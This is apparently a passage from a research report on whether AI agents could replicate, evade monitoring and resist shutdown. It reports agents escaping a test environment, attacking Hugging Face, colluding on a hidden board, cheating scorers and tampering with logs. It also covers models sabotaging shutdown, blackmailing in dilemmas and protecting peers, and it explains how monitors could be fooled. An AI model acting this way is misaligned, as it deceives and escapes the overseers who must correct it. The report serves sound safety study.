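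The objection about the instructions is weak because the study tests capability, and a criminal who wanted a worm would give the same instructions. It would be a good objection if anyone used the study to argue that models would try to spread without being told to, but Zhou and Freeman's forecast is about what small models will be able to do.

Kurtzer's point about the testing software is more serious. For copies to multiply without people, each newly installed model has to start working as an agent and set up the next one. If outside software starts the agents, the experiment has not shown that the copies can do this themselves. Palisade's chain of three copies did show it, but on much better hardware.

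Nobody disputes that the open machines made the test easier. According to Saxton, the researchers describe their results as an upper bound for this reason and acknowledge, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The researchers and Kurtzer agree on what the experiments demonstrated but disagree about whether partial results and a trend are enough to justify a warning.

How much difference a password would make depends on how common open devices are. An agent that finds a device locked could immediately try another, while setting up a model takes it more than a day. Locks would therefore reduce the number of devices it could use more than they would slow it down, at least until open devices became scarce. If one device in a thousand were open, ten million devices would still include 10,000 possible hosts, though many might be too weak to run a useful model or already be infected with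 something else. The study does not establish how many suitable devices are within reach, so the possible size of an outbreak is unknown.

### Removal without a central switch

No single action would shut down a replicator on household devices, but several kinds of companies could hinder it. A manufacturer that still supports a type of device can send an update that fixes the same vulnerability in every one. An internet provider can disconnect a customer's infected device. If the replicator downloads its weights from a public website instead of copying them from device to device, the company that runs the website may notice or block the requests.

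Red Code recommends that defenders watch for large transfers of model files, unexpected traffic between devices, and AI models that run for a long time on consumer electronics. It also suggests decoy devices that would attract a replicator and reveal how it works. These measures would be easier to apply to a model than to a traditional worm, because even a small model is thousands of times larger than most malware and needs far more computing power.

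The owners of the devices are less likely to help. While Saxton's small model was running, the computer carried on with its normal work without slowing down, though it warmed from 54 to 68 degrees. Most people would not notice that, but they would be more likely to notice a model with 4 billion weights, which would have left the same computer less than a gigabyte of memory for its normal work. On cheap hardware, a more capable model is therefore likely to be better at spreading but also more likely to make its host work badly enough for someone to unplug it.

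## Whether unauthorised agents can last against monitoring and response

Agents inside an AI company can reach far better hardware than a television box. But hardly anyone monitors a television box, while staff and automated monitors at an AI company can read what agents do and switch them off. METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether such agents could keep running without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic have since described several real incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions, with enough dates to show how long people took to notice and stop them.

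### METR's assessment of four companies

METR studied agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored agents. METR assessed each company as a whole, rather than one model at its release, so that it could repeat the assessment at regular intervals.

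METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined agents' means, motive and opportunity. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitors had caught a lot of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool them.

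METR judged that agents could start a rogue deployment but not make it robust, meaning that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a minimal deployment has about enough computing power to run one copy of a frontier model. An agent's most likely motive was just to get extra computing power, which would give it a better chance of finishing its assigned task.

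### Why an agent could start but not last

An agent could start a small unauthorised deployment in a few steps, because it often has the same permissions as the employee it works for. Keeping the deployment running for weeks would be harder, because one serious mistake could end it. The agent would have to know who was watching, keep its access, replace anything that failed, and survive an investigation that compared several independent sets of records.

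METR found agents weak at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. Some of the evidence comes from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. Rein wrote 16 plans for defeating the company's monitoring that would work and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. If each plan counted once, a model that guessed would usually get between 11 and 21 of the 32 right, so the test rules out strong judgement but not a slight ability to recognise which plans would work.

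The agents were also poor at stealth. Some of their precautions made them more conspicuous, and their excuses were incoherent. They did badly at open-ended work in general. When testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days on the internet to make money, it earned nothing in any of four runs. This also suggests that a rogue copy would struggle to cover its own costs.

METR's explanation is that agents do best when they can make many small attempts and learn from quick feedback. An agent hiding from an investigator gets little feedback until someone catches it. It also gets very few retries, and retries made a large difference in the earlier calculation about chained steps.

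Rein had much more success than the models and fooled or disabled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's. METR found that the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a model planning to deceive its monitors would probably have to write the plan where they could see it. These findings would be much less reassuring for a model that could plan without writing anything down, or could control what it wrote.

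Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a hostile model within a few days, or at most weeks, even though its monitoring could easily miss any one action. The reason is that the model would need to do so many things. If monitors notice a share c of suspicious actions, independently of one another, the chance that an agent takes n of them unnoticed is

(1 − c)ⁿ

If the chance of catching each action (c) is only 10%, an agent has a 59% chance of taking five actions without being caught, but only a 0.5% chance of taking 50. Even a weak monitor therefore protects well against a large rogue deployment, though not against a minimal one. The calculation fails if the monitors have a blind spot, because an agent that stays inside it can take any number of actions without being caught.

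### Whether the assessment still holds

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months because capabilities were advancing quickly. Companies also badly want the missing abilities. A model that can plan a long project, notice that the plan is failing and change it is worth a lot to customers, and it would also be better at staying hidden. 80,000 Hours notes that nobody knows whether scaling up current training will produce this skill or new methods are needed. Ajeya Cotra, who led the assessment with Hjalmar Wijk, is wary of precise forecasts and writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers find it hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead.

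METR tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early December. It has done narrower work at two of the companies. In October, it stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Neither study provides a new estimate of how long a rogue deployment would last.

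The original assessment was a pilot, and the companies kept some control over it. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and they could redact what they had shared. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. These limits matter more for METR's findings about monitoring, where it relied more on what the companies told it, than for its findings about what agents can do, which it could test itself. Rein tested the monitors from the inside at only one of the four companies.

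### Anthropic's argument about covert capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misaligned models, which are models with aims their developers did not intend, on eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Covert Capabilities*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing, defines these as the ability to carry out harmful side tasks undetected by monitoring systems.

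Anthropic also claims that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would limit the damage from various kinds of misalignment. It is least confident about safeguards in the worst case, where a model is misaligned in all its work and nobody knows. In that case, it considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The first claim supports the ones about safeguards, since a monitor is of little use against a model that can reliably hide from it.

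One of Anthropic's tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and instructs it to complete both without arousing suspicion. *Covert Capabilities* lists the following success rates:

| Model | Completed both tasks undetected |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0–3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 4–5% |

The rates are low enough to support Anthropic's claim. At 5%, a model would fail or attract attention 19 times for every success, and a single detection might be enough to start an investigation. But the most capable of the three models also did best, as expected if the fixed-defence claim is right. The differences between the models are small and could change with a different monitor or set of tasks.

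The trend may have continued. Anthropic ranked a later model, Mythos 5.1, among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks and at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The control over written reasoning is more worrying, because METR's confidence in monitoring depended heavily on models revealing their plans there.

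Anthropic concedes that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Small improvements in judgement and stealth could together make a model much better at staying hidden, just as small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the success rate of a long chain of steps. In that case, a reassuring test of one model would be weak evidence about the next. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, which would make their behaviour in tests a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

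Anthropic has become less confident overall. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a related admission about an unreleased model, that Anthropic's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". That comment seems to concern automated research, but tests of any skill will miss a sudden improvement if models already score near the top.

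METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it adds no independent measurements of how well the models can hide.

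### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started the agents itself, to measure their hacking skill, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense. But nobody had authorised the break-in, and it went on for days. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

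| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs gain access to the internet; around the same time, an internal team sees some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test take control of an internal software server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The server fails, a second alert follows, and staff take the server offline |
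| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents begin to reach the internet by a new route |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed login details and use them to break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to further suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, stops the tests and begins containment |
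| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from that family |

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, had used an unapproved shared message board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested that only one or two agents were responsible.

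#### Detection and shutdown

OpenAI detected the June compromise within about a day but took another eight days to remove the agents' access. In July, the alert that led to the agents' discovery came 11 days after they returned to the internet. By then, the break-in at Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had already announced it. Containment began a day after the alert, and OpenAI shut down the last known version of the main model nine days after that.

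Most of the delay in June came after the alarm had gone off. Staff saw the activity and traced it to a hacking test, where some suspicious behaviour is normal, and the person on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not realise its significance, when they dealt with the failed server in early July. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. A more sensitive alarm would not have fixed this, because someone still had to understand what the agents were doing and have the authority to stop an experiment.

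The July response fits METR's judgement that agents could not survive a high-priority effort to shut them down. Once OpenAI treated the problem as an emergency, staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts within hours. But this was an easy test because the models were running in OpenAI's own evaluations, so the company did not have to find them on outside machines or ask anyone else to turn them off.

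#### The traces the agents left

The agents left messages, accounts, altered files and long written records of their reasoning. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written after the incident, Rein (2026) thinks this is typical and judges that current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding what they do from human reviewers. He warns that such evidence helps only if agents cannot change it, and wants companies to protect the systems that record agents' work as carefully as any other critical security system.

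The agents had already begun to interfere with their records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a general way to cheat on the hacking test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their cheating. Some also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked material.

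OpenAI's assessment is more reassuring. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, and it found little sign that agents were trying to fool human reviewers. Both accounts could be right, because an agent can put false statements in a transcript without altering the underlying log. But an investigator who relied only on the transcripts would have been misled about some of the runs.

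#### Whether the agents resisted removal

OpenAI's account of its response describes no agent trying to prevent its own shutdown. The agents were trying to pass a test, and many had been given problems that no model has ever solved. The incident therefore gives little idea of how long they would have lasted if they had tried to keep running.

On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping every earlier agent would not have prevented this. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems as well as shut down the models, so the problem can continue after the last agent stops.

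Unlike Palisade's experiment, the incident also showed agents losing one route and finding another. OpenAI took the compromised server down on 5 July and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were using a new route to the internet. This is the best field evidence so far for the argument that removal works less well against systems that can adapt.

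This evidence is still limited. The original agents did not survive the takedown, and OpenAI started the new ones. Some of the new agents came from a model that had trained while the earlier message board was in use, so they may have learned the general approach instead of inventing it under pressure. The new agents could also still reach the repaired server. In late July, OpenAI removed that server from the research environment, which is harder to work around than a fix for a particular weakness.

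OpenAI already had a better defence than the one it used in these tests. Its coding product includes a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run checked. Agents with information about the reviewer might have behaved differently. But the result suggests that the defenders lost time in July mainly because they had left their newest models in one of their less protected environments.

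### Faster and slower cases

Detection can be much quicker. Rein cites a case that OpenAI published, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot it was not supposed to use. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. In Palisade's chain of copies, each new copy took an average of 54 minutes, so an agent replicating at that speed could have copied itself, and that copy could have made another, while the person was reviewing its behaviour.

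Detection can also be much slower. In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. A contractor's test setup had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, although they had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, after noticing that the search had missed some files.

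| Case | Start to detection | Detection to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot | 15 minutes | about 2.5 hours |
| OpenAI agents on the internal server, June | 1 day | 8 days |
| OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, July | 11 days | 1 day to start containment, 10 days to the last model version |
| Claude agent in a hacking test, January | about 7 months | none needed; found in old transcripts |

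Detection times in these cases range from minutes to months. The defenders' attention explains the differences better than the models' capability does, and how well the agents hid had little effect. The Claude models left complete transcripts and had been told, and may have believed, that nothing around them was real. Nobody found the January incident sooner because nobody had looked. The agent that OpenAI caught in 15 minutes was working under a monitor that checked for exactly that sort of behaviour.

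*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another OpenAI case, in which agents took over an old German-language wiki to share notes on their tasks. On 26 May, they began to impersonate one of its administrators. The public heard about it only around the start of September. Less is public about when OpenAI staff found out, but Moody believes the company had known for many months. Such a delay can hold up removal, because the owner of an affected system cannot look for an agent, or for anything it left behind, without knowing it was there.

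### Cases that nobody has detected

The table contains only incidents that someone found, so an average of its detection times would be too short. It leaves out any agent that started in June 2026 and will take a year to find, and any agent that ran for a week, finished its task and stopped without anyone noticing. Nobody can calculate the size of this error from the known cases alone.

Anthropic's searches give a rough idea of how many incidents one company might have missed. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

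Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals twice. If one search finds n₁ incidents, another finds n₂, and m of them appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here that gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that Anthropic has found all the incidents. But four incidents are very few to base an estimate on, and the method works only if the two searches are independent. Both of Anthropic's searches relied on transcripts, and the company ran the second after learning what the first had missed. Both would miss an agent whose activity left no transcript, or whose transcript showed no sign of internet access.

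The rate of incidents also depends heavily on what agents are doing. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a very low rate, but most of those transcripts came from work in which the model probably had no access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking test in which the UK institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were switched off. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, about 21%, and affected real people and organisations. Any undetected incidents are more likely to be concentrated where capable agents have broad access and few restrictions, as in this test, than spread evenly across everything agents do.

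Companies can overlook gaps in their own defences for a long time. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a classifier it uses to filter dangerous chemical and biological requests had a gap that went unnoticed for 11 months. The classifier is unrelated to rogue deployments, but the gap lasted that long at a company that tests its safeguards and publishes the failures. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic because they have published the most. A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them.

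## Whether more capable models are more inclined to resist shutdown or replicate

The agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had the skill to break into other organisations' systems, but there is little sign that they were trying to keep themselves running. This fits the view that whether a model resists shutdown depends on its propensity to do so, not its skill. However capable it is, a model that never tries to keep running against its operators' wishes would not resist shutdown unless a person directed it to. It might still keep running by accident, as BobClaw did when Alice stopped the wrong program, but it would not hinder the people looking for it.

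If agents have N opportunities to resist shutdown or replicate, try in a share r of them, and succeed in a share s of those attempts, the number of successes is

N × r × s

In Palisade's replication test, which told models to copy themselves, the success rate rose about 14-fold between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If training had also made the newer model a hundred times less likely to try without being told, it would successfully replicate on its own about a seventh as often as the older one, given the same opportunities. But a model's likelihood of trying is much harder to measure than its success rate, because a test that tells it to replicate can't show whether it would have tried anyway.

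### Agents under heavy load or threat of termination

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave agents tasks in which copying themselves would help, without telling them to do so. The team tested 21 models in two settings, with ten trials per model in each. In both settings, the agent managed an online service on a cluster of computers.

In the first setting, requests arrived faster than the service could handle, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the second, an automated process kept closing copies of the service to free up resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. The agent could replace the lost copies or start a separate group of copies that the process was not shrinking. The researchers call the second option an escape.

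Making some copies was a sensible response, so Zhang and colleagues also recorded how often agents made more copies than the task required. They report that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. The table gives the results for the 13 configurations in the main part of the paper.

| Model | Too many copies, heavy load | Too many copies, termination threat | Escapes, termination threat |
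|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 70% | 0% | 0% |
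| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 100% | 40% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both replicated in every trial under heavy load, but Sonnet 4 made exactly the two copies it needed each time, while Qwen2.5-72B made 6.6 on average. A test of skill alone would have given them the same score. This is good evidence that researchers need to measure propensity separately.

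Zhang and colleagues emphasise the models that became less restrained under threat, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, seven of the 13 configurations became more restrained, and the average rate of making too many copies fell from 45% to 38%. These two rates may not be fully comparable, because the researchers may have counted copies differently in the trials under threat. They report that Qwen2.5-72B replicated in 80% of those trials but created no copies in total.

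The results show no clear trend with capability. Under threat, Qwen3-32B often made too many copies, while the smaller Qwen3-8B never did. o4-mini made too many copies half as often as the older GPT-4o under threat, but six times as often under heavy load. Claude Sonnet 4's 90% is higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70%, but only by two trials.

The effect of reasoning is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it reduces risky replication, and under heavy load both Qwen3 models were less likely to make too many copies when they reasoned first. But under threat, Qwen3-32B made too many copies more often with reasoning, in 70% of trials instead of 40%. The paper still gives it a lower risk score with reasoning (0.70) than without (0.85). The 0.85 conflicts with the paper's formula, under which a model that makes too many copies in 40% of trials cannot score above 0.70.

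In another test under heavy load, the researchers forbade four models to use any of the cluster's resources. o4-mini replicated in two of ten trials instead of nine. When the researchers added that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed, it replicated in three. They call this a concerning tendency to disregard constraints, but one extra trial in ten could easily be chance. They also write that the Claude models stopped replicating, but their table shows this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials despite the ban.

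These experiments are weak evidence that the agents wish to survive. The researchers told the agents that their primary mission was to keep the service running, and nobody told them to accept the closures, so a human administrator might also have started new copies. The company models ran on their developers' servers, so their copies contained the agent's software but not its weights. The results are better evidence of how carefully models use resources than of whether they would resist the people in charge.

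### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade tested whether models would accept a shutdown that interrupted their work. Models solved a series of maths problems, requesting each new one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and continued with the problems.

DIGIT reported that in the first runs, three OpenAI models sabotaged the shutdown at least once despite instructions to allow it. Codex-mini did so most often, in 12 of 100 runs. Palisade suspected that developers who train models on maths and coding problems may accidentally reward getting round obstacles more than following instructions. If so, the training that makes models more capable could also make them more inclined to resist shutdown.

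That October, Palisade released updated experiments, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for 13 models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

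Resistance appears to rise with capability, but part of any rise could reflect greater skill rather than a greater inclination to resist. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so a weaker model that tried to stay on and failed would have looked compliant. Capability also cannot explain the difference between GPT-5 and Grok 4. Both were among the most capable models, but GPT-5 always complied when told to allow shutdown, while Grok 4 usually didn't.

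#### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

A Google DeepMind team thought the models might simply be unsure which instruction took priority. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
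| Shutdown takes priority over the maths problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing its task | 100% |

The 7% overstates the resistance because the team counted any other action as a failure to comply, even saving work first. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 episodes of each version that gave clearer instructions. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. The team concludes that the models were trying to finish their task and that the test provides little evidence of a survival drive. It sees the remaining danger as mainly accidents caused by unclear instructions.

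Palisade's Jeffrey Ladish gives much the same explanation, so the two sides differ mainly on how worrying the behaviour is. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that a model that stays on to finish a task is already following the logic of instrumental convergence. Developers can override this tendency with an explicit instruction, but they cannot write one for every harmful shortcut, and the commenter expects training on longer tasks to strengthen the tendency. A reply distinguished a model that avoids shutdown because of the task in front of it from one that has learned to preserve itself in general. The first description is enough to explain the experiments.

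Perfect compliance in 1,000 episodes is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. If people asked agents to stop a million times a day, that rate would mean up to 3,000 refusals a day.

Thorstad accepts that some future models will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He objects to the further conclusion that they would resist even when staying on would cause a catastrophe, because staying on to finish a maths exercise harms nobody.

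In a newer experiment reported by Fortune (2026), researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect the other model, although that meant defying their instructions. The models' tactics included deception, disabling shutdown mechanisms and copying weights. Neither a goal of finishing the task nor one of staying in operation explains this behaviour, which may owe more to the models' predictions of how an AI character would act. Because all seven protected the other model, the finding doesn't show whether more capable models are more inclined to do so.

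### What the 23-model study found

A single scenario cannot show why a model resists shutdown. If researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, they may have found a desire to survive, or just a prompt that confuses the model. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by changing one feature of a scenario at a time and seeing how the behaviour changed (*Propensity Inference*, 2026).

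The AISI team tested 23 models in 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples. In one environment, an assistant that chooses messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the AI. In another, an AI security analyst could fail to report that an AI system had tried to copy itself out. The researchers call such acts unsanctioned rather than misaligned because some have innocent explanations.

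They varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent that is pursuing its own goals: whether it had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with people's, whether it faced replacement, whether people would review its actions, whether the unsanctioned act would work, and whether its reasoning was private. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The team then fitted a model of the form

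odds of an unsanctioned act = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

where b is the baseline for a particular model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor F. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%.

To calculate how much of the behaviour the strategic factors explained, the team compared how well different versions of the formula fitted the data:

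strategic share = (S − T + B) / 2B

S is the improvement in fit from the strategic factors alone, T the improvement from the other factors alone, and B the improvement from both together. If S were 60, T 50 and B 100, the strategic share would be 55%. The actual share was slightly over half, with most models between 30% and 70%. The team divided the models into four groups by capability and found no trend in the influence of strategic factors across the groups.

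This counts against a simple prediction from instrumental convergence, that more intelligent models will respond increasingly to strategic considerations. So does the finding that models committed unsanctioned acts at similar rates whether or not the acts would achieve anything, because an agent that resisted in order to stay in operation should care a great deal about whether its acts would work. The researchers caution that the clues they gave about this were often subtle, so models may have missed them.

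#### Greater sensitivity to goal conflicts

More capable models responded more strongly to conflicts between their goals and people's. The effect was largest in three Claude 4.5 models, especially in an environment where a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user to clarify and didn't send it. This counted as unsanctioned behavior, but it could also be reasonable caution, so models that are more sensitive to conflict aren't necessarily more willing to resist.

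The trend could also reflect differences in how companies train their models. All three Meta models were in the least capable group, all three Google models were in the next, and the top two groups contained only Anthropic and OpenAI models.

The study measured how strongly each factor changed behaviour, not whether more capable models misbehave more often overall. Suppose a threat of replacement raises one model's rate of misconduct from 0.1% to 0.2% and another's from 10% to 18%. The threat roughly doubles the odds of misconduct for both models, so they are about equally sensitive to it, but the second misbehaves about a hundred times as often. Misconduct could therefore become more or less common as models become more capable, even though strategic influence shows no trend.

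The scenarios were also unusual, because early versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour and the team changed them until some appeared. The team tested each change on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models to avoid biasing the scenarios towards the result it was looking for. This makes comparisons between factors more reliable, but the scenarios are still unlike ordinary work. The Claude 4.5 models also often mentioned that they might be in a test.

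### More chances to misbehave

People give more capable models longer tasks, which raises the number of opportunities to misbehave (N in the opening formula) even if the models are no more inclined to misbehave at any one step. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying something unwanted with each action, it will do so in about 0.5% of tasks that take 50 actions and 39% of tasks that take 5,000.

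OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this problem in a model the company had trained for long tasks, which failed in ways that tests before release had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company also described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

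As models become better behaved, their inclinations may also become harder to check. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's tests indicate that GPT-6 Astra respects safety restrictions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its written reasoning is less useful for monitoring. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar concern about Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

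### Training as a check on propensity

The best evidence that developers can reduce models' propensity to resist shutdown comes from Anthropic's work on fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model reading a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can use the affair to blackmail the executive. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) calls this a goal–harm conflict, because the model must either do harm to preserve its assigned goal or refuse and accept losing that goal.

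*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to refuse. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in three dilemmas, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
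| Similar examples in which it also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of examples, though it had about a twenty-eighth as much text and no scenes of an AI facing shutdown. The model trained on the advice also did best in a broader audit of misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These improvements persisted through later trial-and-error training.

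Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was mainly a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, so in their view the model drew on stories about AI from its earlier training when it had to act on its own. If they are right, greater capability did not make the misbehaviour inevitable.

Among Anthropic's models, training had a larger effect than capability, at least on these tests. Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this misbehaviour than Sonnet 4, the less capable model released with it. But after Anthropic changed its training, the still more capable Opus 4.5 scored zero.

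Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a near-zero blackmail rate on a test after training on very similar scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem from testers without solving it. They also acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence of how their better methods will work on more capable models, and that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions.

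#### How far the improvements carry over

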